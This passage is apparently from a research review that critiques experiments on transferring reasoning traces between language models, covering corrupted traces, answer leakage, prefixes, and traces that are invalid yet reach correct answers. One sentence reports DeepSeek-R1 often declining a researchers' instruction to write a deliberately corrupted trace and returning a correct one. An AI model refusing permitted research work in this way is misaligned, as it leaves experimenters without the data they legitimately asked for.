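Average accuracy hides gains and losses that cancel out. Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, counted the two kinds of change separately. They gave traces from four authors to seven readers with 2 to 70 billion parameters and used three measures:

- agreement = questions on which reader and author give the same answer / all questions
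- errors corrected = wrong answers that become right with the trace / questions the reader gets wrong alone
- correct answers lost = right answers that become wrong with a corrupted trace / questions the reader gets right alone.

For the last two measures, they used only questions that all four authors had answered correctly. Each author also wrote the corrupted version of its own trace, so that a change of style wouldn't give it away. The instructions asked for one subtle but fatal error and no final answer. Averaged over all 28 pairs of author and reader, the results were:

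| Benchmark | Agreement | Errors corrected | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 96.6% | 73.2% | 49.2% |
| SVAMP (short maths problems) | 96.0% | 73.4% | 40.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 81.9% | 64.0% | 27.9% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 80.5% | 74.0% | 29.9% |

The high agreement on maths is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model reading a trace could have matched the answer of the model that wrote it by copying the last number. The models writing the traces had to end them with the answer, and Aggarwal and colleagues don't report removing it. The corrupted traces were supposed to contain no final answer, so they differed from the originals in more than the error. A fairer comparison would delete the answer from both.

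The next table shows how much the results varied between readers and between authors. Each number is the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest average.

| Benchmark | Errors corrected: readers | Errors corrected: authors | Correct answers lost: readers | Correct answers lost: authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 50 | 6 | 36 | 62 |
| SVAMP | 45 | 6 | 25 | 58 |
| ARC-Challenge | 50 | 10 | 20 | 43 |
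| CommonsenseQA | 34 | 10 | 18 | 38 |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that how much a trace helps depends mostly on the model reading it, while how much it harms depends mostly on the model that wrote it. Their results support this within their experiment, but the experiment's design explains much of the pattern.

All the author models had answered these questions correctly, so their traces had little room to differ in quality. The reader models did differ, and not only in reasoning ability. On the science questions, Gemma 3 12B scored 50 out of 757 (7%) without a trace, although guessing would give about 25% and the much smaller Gemma 2 2B scored 524. The larger model was probably answering in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. The traces "corrected" 95% of its errors, but if format was the problem, many of those corrections were to the format. Without this model, the gap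 in benefit between readers on the science questions falls from 50 points to 24, which is still larger than the gap between authors.

The harm depended on how well each model sabotaged its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 often declined to corrupt its trace and returned a correct one, and the models that read its traces lost only 15% of their correct answers on GSM8K. Models that read Phi-4-reasoning's corrupted traces lost 77%. The harm from the other two models' traces differed by only 4 to 12 points, depending on the benchmark. So most of the variation comes from one model that often refused and another that was unusually effective. This matters when choosing models for a system in which they pass reasoning to each other, but it doesn't show that some models' unintentional mistakes mislead readers more than others'.

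A larger reader didn't necessarily lose fewer correct answers. Llama 3.1 70B lost more than Phi-4 14B on all four benchmarks. Some individual figures are based on few questions, however. Gemma 2 2B had only 40 correct answers to lose on GSM8K.

Some of the corrupted traces were also incoherent. Two people and a language model judged a sample of 1,000 and agreed on 925, of which they judged 227, about a quarter, incoherent. A trace with bad logic and wrong numbers still counted as coherent if it was a recognisable attempt at the question. Some models that read the traces may therefore have stopped answering correctly because the text was incoherent, rather than because they followed a plausible error.

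### The same words in a different order

A reader might also get the answer from a few useful words. In the QT example, "Bazett" and "0.894" could be enough for a model that knows the formula, even if the sentences around them made no sense. Shuffling the trace tests this because it keeps the same tokens but removes the argument. If the shuffled version works as well as the original, the reader didn't need the argument.

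*The Answer Is Not the State* (Liao and Li, 2026) used this control with the diffusion language models Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA. Most language models write from left to right, but a diffusion model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over many steps, in an order that can vary. An experimenter can therefore stop it partway, replace the reasoning, blank out the answer and let the model fill it in again.

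They used 150 multiple-choice questions that require combining facts. Each model answered every question with a correct supporting passage and again with an altered passage that supported a wrong answer. Liao and Li then moved the reasoning from one run to the other, leaving the recipient's passage in place. Author and reader were therefore the same model, so the experiment tests what a piece of reasoning does to an answer, not whether it transfers between models. The table shows how often the rebuilt answer was correct, averaged over the three models:

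| Reasoning supplied | Recipient has the correct passage | Recipient has the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | 70.4% | 29.1% |
| From the run with the opposite passage | 54.0% | 48.2% |
| The same opposite reasoning, shuffled | 86.2% | 23.8% |
| From a run with no supporting passage | 61.8% | 35.1% |
| None, so the model writes it again | 96.9% | 9.1% |

Reasoning from the opposite run pulled answers towards the passage the recipient couldn't see. Compared with the shuffled version, this reasoning lowered accuracy by 32.2 points when the recipient had the correct passage and raised accuracy by 24.4 points when the recipient had the altered one. The average effect of 28.3 points can't come from the words alone, because the shuffled version contained the same words.

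But much of this effect occurs even when the reasoning wasn't written for the opposite answer. With the correct passage in place, reasoning from a run with no supporting passage also lowered accuracy, to 61.8%, which accounts for 24.4 of the 32.2 points. Coherent reasoning seems to draw the models away from the passage even when it isn't based on the opposite evidence, whereas they could largely disregard shuffled text and answer from the passage.

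Liao and Li also point out that shuffling makes text less fluent, so the control can't separate the effect of an argument from the effect of readable prose. Fluent reasoning about an unrelated question would be a useful second control. Liao and Li didn't remove answers from the reasoning before giving it to the other model. A coherent passage might therefore state "the answer is Paris", which shuffling would break up, leaving "Paris" as a loose word.

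The experiments on transfer between models had no shuffled control. They compared giving a model a trace with giving it no trace or another readable trace, so they don't show whether the model needed the trace's argument or only its key terms and numbers.

### From the same answer to the same strategy

In a later summary of the transplant results, Pal (2026) argues in *Model Lakes for Cross-Model Understanding* that traces capture "transferable reasoning structure beyond correct answers", because they also lead other models to the same wrong answers. Agreement on wrong answers can't be explained by the receiving models already being able to produce the right answer, but it doesn't show that they followed the steps in the trace. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, also found that full traces brought weaker models close to the accuracy of the models that wrote them,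 but attribute this to a mixture of copied answers, continued reasoning and the weaker models' own competence.

A reader may accept whatever conclusion the text seems to support. Both main experiments encouraged this. Aggarwal and colleagues ended their prompt with "Using the logic provided, what is the final answer?", which gives the reader little reason to question the logic. Pal and colleagues put the trace in the section for the reader's own reasoning and closed that section, so the reader had to answer next. By contrast, models that could keep reasoning nearly always recovered from a wrong step in von Recum and colleagues' experiments. Readers in a transplant may therefore defer to the text because they have no opportunity to object.

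Deference and following a strategy can look the same. One way to tell them apart is to cut the QT trace just after the square root and change 0.894 to 0.849. A reader that finishes the calculation with the trace's number will answer 471, and one that recalculates the square root will answer 447. Any other answer suggests confusion. Aggarwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as harm, so their results don't distinguish readers that followed the error from readers that got confused.

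Copying is a problem even when the experimenter tries to prevent it. Pal and colleagues ran their transplants with and without the stated answers. The difference was large for their smallest reader, Nemotron, which scored 39% with gpt-oss's full traces and 26% without the answers. Since gpt-oss scored 43% either way, the recovered share fell from 88% to 48%. With QwQ's traces, the share fell only from 100% to 86%, so the pair in the worked example is favourable.

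Removing the answers from the three strongest authors' traces changed the larger readers' accuracy by at most six points in either direction. Perhaps these readers could finish the calculation themselves. The filter may also have left some answers in place, because it could only keep or delete whole sentences. For example, it could not remove the answer from "The square root of 0.8 is 0.894, and 400/0.894 = 447" without also removing the step that produced it.

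Shared training is harder to rule out. Four of the five models that Pal and colleagues used, all except gpt-oss, belong to the Qwen family, so they may have learned the same formulas and phrases. A trace that another Qwen model can follow could be too terse for a model from a different family. The best evidence against this explanation is that OpenThinker got its highest score, 44%, from gpt-oss's traces. Transfer from the Qwen models to gpt-oss remains largely untested. No single Qwen model's traces raised gpt-oss above the 45% it scored with no reasoning, so there was no gain to recover.

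Because of shared training, author and reader may also have memorised the same benchmark questions. To check this, Aggarwal and colleagues generated 250 new questions in the style of each benchmark and found similar results. On the new GSM8K-style questions, readers corrected 75.3% of their errors and lost 50.1% of their correct answers to corrupted traces. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain the main pattern, but the readers could still have known the methods.

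A reader model that already knows Bazett's formula may need only its name. The trace then just reminds the reader of a strategy it already has. A stronger test would train an author model to use an invented formula, remove the stated answers from its traces, and give the traces to a reader that had never seen the formula. If the reader then got the right values, and a shuffled trace didn't help, the method would almost certainly have come from the text.

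## Giving another model only part of the reasoning

An experimenter can narrow down which part of a trace helped the reader by giving it a little more of the trace each time and noting how much it had seen when it first succeeded. Transplanting only the full trace can't provide this information.

Cheng and colleagues gave traces from three authors to four weaker readers on three sets of problems:

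- AIME: competition maths problems whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999
- MMLU-Pro: exam questions with ten options
- ZebraLogic: logic puzzles whose answer is a grid showing, for example, who lives in each house and which phone they own.

With the full trace, the readers came within an average of 0.17 percentage points of the author's accuracy on AIME, 0.46 on MMLU-Pro and 3.63 on ZebraLogic. This closed about 99.6%, 98% and 94% of the gap between the readers' accuracy with their own reasoning and the author's accuracy. The prefixes show that the traces work in different ways on the three sets, although the full traces seem to work equally well on all of them.

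### Forced answers and free continuations

The experiment had four steps:

1. Have each author solve every problem once, and save its trace.
2. Split the trace into ten parts of roughly equal length, and build ten prefixes from the first part, the first two parts, and so on.
3. Give each prefix to each reader twice, once with a forced answer and once with a free continuation.
4. Sample five answers each time and keep the most common one.

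Cheng and colleagues also recorded each trace's leak, the first prefix that explicitly states the correct final answer. The last two rows of the table show how often a reader's first correct answer came before the leak.

| | AIME | MMLU-Pro | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' accuracy | 70–84% | 76–83% | 80–96% |
| Readers' accuracy with their own reasoning | 16–46% | 41–63% | 8–62% |
| First correct forced answer came before the leak | 5.5% | 64.4% | 40.1% |
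| First correct free continuation came before the leak | 88.1% | – | 77.1% |

When the readers had to answer without continuing the reasoning, 94.5% of the first correct answers on AIME came at or after the leak, the point where the trace states the answer. The readers' own ability hardly mattered in this setting. With Qwen3-4B as the author, the four readers' accuracy rose almost equally as the prefix grew, although one of them solves 16% of the problems alone and another 46%. Readers that could continue the reasoning usually succeeded before the leak.

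The readers' own knowledge mattered more on MMLU-Pro. Their scores already differed with no prefix, and stayed in roughly the same order until near the end of the trace. Chance probably contributed too, because a reader that guesses among ten options gets another try at each prefix, and one lucky guess counts as its first success. Cheng and colleagues don't give a free-continuation figure for this set because they couldn't separate the effect of the prefix from what the readers already knew.

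A ZebraLogic answer has many cells, so a trace can reveal most of the answer without stating all of it. When readers first gave a correct forced answer, the prefix had stated 82.8% of the cells on average. When they first answered correctly under free continuation, the prefix had stated only 37.7%, and the readers worked out the rest.

### How well leakage explains the results

Cheng and colleagues detected leakage on AIME by searching the trace for the correct number, which can produce false alarms. In the 7^100 example, a search for the answer 1 would find it in "the remainders repeat as 2, 4, 3, 1", which comes before any conclusion. AIME answers usually have more digits, but a number like 25 can still turn up in an intermediate step. Such false alarms make the leak seem earlier than it is, which raises the 94.5% and lowers the 88.1%.

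The search can also miss a leak. Many AIME problems ask for m + n, where m/n is a fraction in its lowest terms. If a trace contains 7/18 but not yet 25, the problem is nearly solved, but the search finds no leak. Such misses make free continuation look more effective than it is. On the other two sets, a language model looked for the leak, and its judgement matched the researchers' in all 100 cases they checked by hand.

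Even with perfect detection, the timing can't prove that the readers copied the answer, because the prefix that contains the answer usually also contains the finished derivation. Copying is still the more likely explanation on AIME, because a reader with 0.6 billion parameters would probably be worse than one with 8 billion at using a competition-level derivation.

### What helps before the answer appears

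The 88.1% for free continuation seems to include problems that the readers could solve without a prefix. Cheng and colleagues excluded those in a later analysis and found 494 cases in which a reader failed alone but succeeded with a prefix that had not yet leaked the answer. Their accuracy figures imply about 708 combinations of author, reader and problem in which the reader failed alone, so some leak-free prefix led to the correct answer in roughly 70% of them.

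A language model sorted the 494 prefixes by the kind of help they gave. It labelled 235 as approach-level, meaning they set up a way to solve the problem, and 234 as derivation-level, meaning they contained concrete progress. The other 25 were mixed or unclear. The split is approximate because the researchers agreed with only 42 of the 50 labels they checked.

One of the approach-level prefixes concerns a game in which two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens. It includes the rule that a position is losing if every move leaves the opponent in a winning position, and a suggestion to work up from small cases. The reader still has to work through those cases and notice that a position is losing when the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5.

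One derivation-level prefix, from a problem about three whole numbers that add up to 300, reaches the equation 100(ab + bc + ca) − abc = 2,000,000. The reader still has to see that this makes (100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) equal to zero, so one of the numbers must be 100, and then count the solutions. The answer, 601, does not appear in the prefix.

These examples suggest that the prefixes carried useful strategy, but the 70% figure is generous because a reader could try up to ten prefixes and only one had to work. Even without help, a reader that only sometimes solves a problem would often succeed at least once in ten attempts. The experiment lacked a control that gave the reader the same number of attempts with no prefix.

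Cheng and colleagues also tested whether agreement between readers could show that a prefix was sufficient when the correct answer is unknown. On AIME with forced answers, 67% of the points at which all four readers first agreed came after the leak. The share rose to 92% when agreement had to last for two consecutive prefixes. Stopping the author there used 82% of its trace without reducing accuracy. Lasting agreement is therefore a useful signal, but on AIME it mostly shows that the trace has already stated the answer.

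### Scoring authors by how much their prefixes help

Roytburg and colleagues used prefixes to compare authors instead of readers. They ran their twelve authors on 5,000 competition maths problems (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 law school admission questions (LSAT). The main scores use only traces that ended in a correct answer.

The researchers cut each trace after every third sentence and gave each resulting prefix to Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, two small models without special training in reasoning. The models could write up to 1,024 more tokens, and had to answer immediately if they hadn't produced an answer by then. Without any of the trace, they solved only 20 to 27% of each problem set.

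The first score, first-order transfer utility, is the readers' average accuracy over all prefix lengths:

first-order transfer utility = (1/n) × Σ m(x)

Here m(x) is the readers' accuracy when they see the first x% of the trace, and n is the number of lengths. Roytburg and colleagues used 50 lengths, in steps of 2%.

The second score measures how evenly the help is spread. For each trace, they found the length at which the reader was first correct. If h(x) is the share of these first successes that fall at length x, then:

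second-order transfer utility = −Σ h(x) ln h(x) / ln n

This is 1 if the first successes are spread evenly and 0 if they all fall at the same length. Traces on which the reader never succeeds don't count. In this invented example, each author writes ten traces, and a reader that becomes correct stays correct:

| | Correct at 25% | At 50% | At 75% | At 100% | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
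| Author A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Author B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Author C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.2 | 0 |

A and B help equally on average, but B gives all its help at the start. The second-order score can't distinguish B from C, which gives all its help at the end. In the real data, this score also correlates at −0.91 with trace length, so it may largely measure how short an author's traces are.

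### Do stronger authors help less?

The correlation of −0.39 between an author's accuracy and its first-order transfer utility is weaker evidence than it looks. Roytburg and colleagues calculated it over 36 points, one for each author on each problem set. On the maths problems, authors were more accurate and their prefixes helped less often than on the science questions. This difference produces a negative correlation even if stronger authors are no less helpful than weaker ones on the same problems. Within each problem set, the same published figures give correlations of about −0.25 for maths, −0.13 for science and −0.06 for the law school questions. With only twelve authors, none of these is distinguishable from zero.

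The choice of problems may also favour weak authors. The formula averages over every problem that the author solved, although one passage in the paper says the researchers used only problems that all the authors solved. If they followed the formula, an author that solves only the easier problems is scored only on those, and the readers also do better on them.

The data therefore give little reason to think that stronger models generally write less helpful traces, although a strong model can. gpt-oss-120b was the most accurate of the models that wrote traces, but its traces ranked only eleventh, ninth and ninth on the three sets.

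Roytburg and colleagues checked whether trace length explained the scores, since longer traces tended to help more. After they removed the part of each score that length could predict, the new ranking of authors had a correlation of 0.73 with the original. Within each problem set, the correlations were 0.41 for maths, 0.44 for science and 0.80 for the law school questions, and only the last was statistically significant. Length could therefore explain much of the ranking in maths and science. It doesn't explain the negative relationship with accuracy, which barely changed, from −0.39 to −0.37.

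To check whether the prefixes were leaking answers, the researchers recalculated the scores using only prefixes in which the correct answer hadn't appeared. Across the three question sets, the new rankings had correlations of 0.87, 0.61 and 0.92 with the originals. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which had ranked first overall, fell from first to sixth on maths, from second to ninth on science and from first to fourth on the law school questions, because much of its apparent helpfulness came from prefixes that already contained the answer. OpenReasoning-32B ranked first on all three sets in the new rankings.

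Even when the traces were wrong, readers did better with authors whose correct traces had been helpful. Success was 33 points lower on average than with correct traces, but the ranking of authors stayed similar, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.81. If the scores measured only how easily a reader could copy the final answer, the most helpful authors should have misled readers the most when their traces were wrong.

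When Roytburg and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B as the reader, the four Qwen-based models that had written reasoning moved up the ranking by an average of two places on maths, one on science and half a place on the law school questions. Shared training helps, but not enough to explain most of the ranking.

### Interrupting a model with another problem

A reader may also need to reject misleading reasoning. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, tested this on 15 open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Their recoverability test interrupts a model's correct trace with text about a different problem:

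1. Keep the first 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80% of the model's correct trace.
2. Add "Wait. Let me think", followed by the first 20% of the same model's trace for another problem.
3. Let the model continue freely, and check whether it solves the original problem.

The main maths test used 200 problems that every model had solved in eight out of eight attempts. After the interruption, they solved them 74.9% of the time on average. In a similar test on coding problems, the average was 59.1%. The table shows five of the models on the maths test:

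| Model | Average score on maths benchmarks | Recovery | Recovery when interrupted at the start | Recovery with the first paragraph kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9% | 98.4% | 97.0% | 96.4% |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3% | 29.3% | 18.0% | 56.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3% | 69.8% | 21.0% | 84.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.5% | 79.7% | 53.0% | 79.0% |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6% | 33.4% | 16.5% | 57.1% |

The model with the highest benchmark score had the second-lowest recovery rate, while one of the smallest models recovered almost every time. Interruptions at the start reduced recovery the most, and Li and Goyal suspected this was because the model hadn't yet restated the problem. When they kept the opening paragraph of the original trace, the recovery rate was at least 79% for every model except LIMO-32B and AM-Thinking-32B. The model can still see the question, so the restatement adds no information,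 but it seems to help the model return to the question.

Li and Goyal treat low recovery as a weakness, which makes sense for systems in which models work together. Low recovery is also evidence that a model's answers depend on its trace, because a model that didn't use its trace would recover every time. AM-Thinking-32B failed two-thirds of the time on problems it could reliably solve. Counting how many of its wrong answers were correct for the other problem would show whether it had followed the inserted text or whether the text had only disrupted its reasoning.

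These recovery rates are much lower than those in von Recum and colleagues' experiments, where models almost always recovered from a wrong step. A wrong step conflicts with the text around it, so the model can correct it locally, whereas here the model has to detect that a long, coherent passage belongs to a different problem. Whether the passage came from the same model or another one made little difference, so unfamiliar style probably wasn't the main difficulty.

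Training affects recovery too. Small models that Li and Goyal trained on AM-Thinking-32B's correct traces recovered less often than those trained on traces from QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B, despite similar benchmark scores. Further training with rewards for correct answers raised their recovery by 15 to 29 points. This suggests that a model can learn to follow its trace too closely even when every example is correct.

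### Problems the reader can't solve alone

To test guidability, Li and Goyal chose problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts. They gave that model the first 20, 40, 60 or 80% of a trace from a stronger model (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B) and let it continue. Only ten of the models failed enough maths problems to be included.

On the problems that were hard for all ten models, none of them averaged more than 9.2%. On the problems that were hard for each particular model, the averages were 20 to 35%. The results for R1-Llama-8B illustrate the difference:

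| Share of the trace given | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved, problems hard for all ten models | 5.2% | 5.8% | 10.4% | 13.3% |
| Solved, problems hard for this model | 20.8% | 29.6% | 40.0% | 49.7% |
| Prefix already contained the answer, problems hard for this model | 5.4% | 15.7% | 27.6% | 34.8% |

Li and Goyal conclude that models can't use guidance to go beyond their own limits. They point out that the average success rate was 26.7%, but 18.6% of the prefixes for the models' own hard problems already contained the answer. Some models did worse than they would have by copying the answer whenever the prefix contained it. With 80% of the trace, R1-Qwen-1.5B solved 43.0% of its problems, although 46.2% of the prefixes contained the answer.

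But the leaked answers can't account for all the successes. Even if R1-Llama-8B had succeeded every time a 20% prefix contained the answer, that would explain only 5.4 of its 20.8 points, so at least 15.4 points must come from prefixes without the answer. The reader could also solve some of these problems without help up to one time in eight, or 12.5%. Even allowing for that, the shortest prefixes gave a modest gain, so Li and Goyal's conclusion is too strong for these problems, though it fits fairly well for the problems that were hard for every model.

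On problems that the readers could already solve every time, success stayed between 98.1 and 99.7% when they were given another model's prefix. The prefix didn't disrupt the readers, but this doesn't show that they could use it, because they could have ignored it and solved the problem themselves.

Success was higher on coding problems, at up to 47.3% on the shared set. Li and Goyal also tested each reader on its own hard coding problems, forcing it to answer immediately after the prefix. Letting the readers continue freely instead added less than one point on average for three of the seven, which fits Li and Goyal's argument that the readers weren't really continuing the reasoning. It added 7 to 14 points for the other four, so they probably did build on what they received.

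### Why some readers benefit and others don't

Cheng and colleagues' readers often succeeded with partial traces, but Li and Goyal's rarely did on the shared maths problems. The choice of readers can't fully explain the difference, because both experiments included R1-Llama-8B and Qwen3-1.7B.

The choice of problems probably matters most. With the same authors and prefix lengths, R1-Llama-8B averaged 35.0% on problems hard for it and 8.7% on problems hard for all ten models. Cheng and colleagues used every AIME problem from three years, so their readers could already solve many of them. Even the problems a reader failed alone could be much easier than Li and Goyal's. A reader that solves a problem in two of five attempts may fail the majority vote, but Li and Goyal would exclude that problem.

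The scoring differs too. Cheng and colleagues count the first success at any of ten prefixes, while Li and Goyal average over four. A reader that succeeded only with the 80% prefix would score 25% on that problem in Li and Goyal's test, but Cheng and colleagues would record a success.

Prefix length also explains why full traces look so much better. In Roytburg and colleagues' correct traces, the answer typically first appeared 87 to 89% of the way through. Li and Goyal gave readers no more than 80% of a trace, so the readers often had to finish the solution themselves. Cheng and colleagues found near-complete recovery with full traces, from which a reader could usually copy the answer.

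The models that wrote the reasoning also differed. Cheng and colleagues used models with 4 to 20 billion parameters, and a small model's solution may be easier for a small reader to follow. Li and Goyal mostly used much larger models, but found no extra benefit when the reader had been trained on traces from the model guiding it. Their hardest problems were also harder than most of those Cheng and colleagues used, so comparing the two studies can't separate the effect of hard-to-follow reasoning from that of problem difficulty.

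*Reasoning Relay* supports the more optimistic result, at least for ordinary maths reasoning. In its experiments, traces from Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B were cut at early, middle and late points, and smaller models from the same family and the other one continued them. The combined traces often preserved the accuracy and logical structure of the originals, and sometimes improved them. The evaluation used a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. Roytburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between transfer utility and the scores of a different process reward model, so a high score for a combined trace doesn't show that the prefix helped the model that continued it.

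None of these experiments shows how much a partial trace helps on problems the reader cannot solve alone. A direct test would sort problems by how often the reader solves them without help, then give it increasingly long prefixes of the trace, in steps of a tenth, stopping before the answer appears. It would compare the reader's success rate with each prefix to its success rate over the same number of attempts from scratch. Using traces from both small and large models on the same problems would also show whether readers fail because the trace is hard to follow or because the remaining steps are too difficult.

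## Checking traces by program and training models on altered traces

A program checks a trace more strictly than a person or a model does, because it can't fill in a missing step or silently correct a wrong one. It carries out each written step, or compares it with the problem, and accepts the trace as valid if every step passes. If any step fails, it rejects the trace.

An invalid trace is never a correct derivation, but its steps could still have led the model to the correct answer, depending on the error. For example, a program would reject a trace for 7^100 mod 5 that lists the remainders as 2, 4, 2, 1 instead of 2, 4, 3, 1, but a person following that trace would still answer 1.

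Ordinary prose is too ambiguous for a program to check, so researchers have used artificial problems with known solutions and trained small models to write their traces in a fixed format.

### Word problems with known solutions

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a generator of grade-school word problems that Tian Ye and other researchers had built to study how models learn to reason. One of its problems, lightly reworded, goes like this:

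- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut).
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- How many organs does each salt marsh have?

There are 18 + 3 = 21 manatees per marsh, so each manatee also has 21 salivary glands and 21 + 18 = 39 organs. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23, so 39 becomes 16. The marsh then has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which becomes 14, and the walruses don't affect this count.

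The generator builds each problem from a graph that records which quantities depend on which others. It can therefore write a correct trace automatically, and a program can use the same graph to check a model's trace. Once it has parsed the text, the program checks that:

- the trace defines every name before using it
- each step uses exactly the quantities that the graph prescribes
- the arithmetic is right
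- the last step defines the quantity in the question.

Puduppully and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations (the manatee problem has five). Every training trace was valid and contained no unnecessary steps. They then tested the model on 4,096 problems at each of several levels:

| Operations | 15 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
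| Correct answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 77.8% | 67.8% | 58.0% |
| Share of correct answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 21.4% | 31.6% |

The share of correct answers with invalid traces remained substantial in further runs. A second model solved only 47.3% of the hardest problems, but about 32% of its correct answers also had invalid traces. Doubling the training reduced the share only to about 29%.

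At 23 operations, 750 correct answers followed an invalid trace. The program rejected those traces for these reasons:

| Reason | Traces |
|---|---|
| The text didn't parse | 352 |
| A name was undefined, redefined or out of order | 14 |
| A step used the wrong quantity, but this didn't change its result | 234 |
| A step used the wrong quantity and got a wrong value, but the model later multiplied it by zero | 119 |
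| A step used the wrong quantity, and the error cancelled out or the model never used the value | 24 |
| Another mismatch with the problem | 7 |

None of these traces failed on arithmetic. A program that only carried out the written equations would have accepted the 384 traces in the last four rows, because finding their faults requires comparing them with the problem. In one trace, the model should have added 7 to the number of organs per owl but added it to the number of cells per owl. Both numbers were zero, so the sum was the same.

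In at least 353 of the 750 traces, the written equations lead to the right number by luck. Zeros make such luck common, and about 15% of the problems have 0 as their answer. Some of the parsing failures are also minor. In a published example, the model wrote a capital U where it had defined a lowercase u, which a person would probably ignore. The 31.6% is a good measure of how often the trace isn't a correct derivation, but it overstates how often the trace would be useless to a forgiving reader.

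Looking only at correct answers also hides how closely validity and correctness remain linked. On the hardest problems, 94% of valid traces led to a correct answer, compared with 32% of invalid ones. A valid trace is still strong evidence that the answer is right, even though a right answer has become weak evidence that the trace is valid. (Valid traces can lead to wrong answers because the program checks which quantities a step uses, but not how it combines them.)

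An invalid trace can also be faithful. If the model really used the number of cells where it needed the number of organs, the trace accurately recorded the model's mistake. Puduppully and colleagues state that they didn't measure faithfulness.

### Reading traces that a program can't check

Commercial models write free-form traces, so Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, classified the traces by reading them, with help from a language model and a fixed set of criteria. This is less strict than checking them by program, and some of the texts were only summaries of the model's reasoning.

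The task was to count identical items, such as a long row of "a"s separated by commas. Dai and Fan define a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it gives the exact count more than half the time. Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

In 434 of 697 incorrect traces (62%), a reader could not derive the model's answer from the text. Some traces gave a number before any counting and then presented it as confirmed. Others described a method without carrying it out, contradicted their own answer or ran out of space. Dai and Fan also sorted all 697 traces by type of failure. In the largest group, with 247 traces, the model rewrote the sequence at a different length and counted that copy. These errors resemble the wrong-quantity errors in the word problems, because the model may have counted correctly but counted the wrong sequence.

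Wrong answers, unsurprisingly, often come with poor traces. Traces with correct answers are more informative because some show success without a written derivation. Dai and Fan examined 80 correct answers on sequences longer than the model's capacity, and in 30 of the traces the model never carried out a count. In one case, a model with a capacity of 132 was given 198 items. It stopped its tally at 93, wrote that it would "settle on 198", and was right. Someone working from that tally could reach 198 only by copying the model's answer.

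Dai and Fan take this as a sign that the model already had the count internally. That is plausible for 198, which would be an unlikely number to guess. But models are usually wrong beyond their capacity, so some of their correct answers there will be lucky guesses. A summary might also leave out a count that the full trace contained. And since Dai and Fan only sampled the correct traces on shorter sequences, 30 out of 80 isn't an estimate of the rate among correct answers in general.

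Traces also hardly help with counting. Across 77 models that Dai and Fan tested with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero. They suggest that a running count of identical items is hard to use because nothing ties a written number to a place in the sequence. When models tracked objects that swapped places, and could write down each new position, reasoning raised the capacity of 12 out of 13, with a median increase of 4.6 times. I expect traces and answers to disagree most on tasks where traces help least, so the 62% probably doesn't carry over to tasks where writing things down helps.

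### Training on another maze's trace

To apply the test during training, an experimenter can pair altered traces with correct answers, train a model on them, and check whether it solves new problems. Roger did this with paraphrases meant to preserve the traces' meaning, whereas swapping or scrambling traces destroys it. The natural baseline is a model trained on answers alone, because if training on altered traces works no better, the traces have lost all their benefit.

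Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. At each step, A\* picks the cell with the lowest value of

f = g + h

from a list of cells waiting for exploration. Here g is the number of moves from the start and h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. A cell that is 4 moves from the start, and 3 columns and 2 rows from the goal, has f = 4 + 5 = 9. A\* then closes that cell and adds its free neighbours to the list. The trace records every addition and closure, so a program can rerun the search and reject, for instance, a step into a wall.

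For the swapped version, Valmeekam and colleagues gave each training maze the trace of a different maze but kept its own correct path. They used 500,000 mazes of one type for training and tested on five types. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while the other two types can have them. The table shows how often the models found a legal path:

| Training mazes | Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
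|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | None | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Correct | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson | Swapped | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls | Correct | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls | Swapped | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they did about as well as the others or better. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that models trained on corrupted traces generalise better to unfamiliar problems. For the models trained on Wilson mazes, almost all the evidence for this is the 11.7% in one column. For those trained on random walls, the model trained on swapped traces did better on every type of maze, including by 33 points on the type it had trained on, so its advantage wasn't specific to unfamiliar mazes.

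A more likely explanation is that running A\* correctly in text is hard. The random-walls model trained on correct traces made a formatting error in 31% of its traces, compared with 4% for the model trained on swapped traces. A model trained on swapped traces can write any search-like text and then work out the path directly from the maze.

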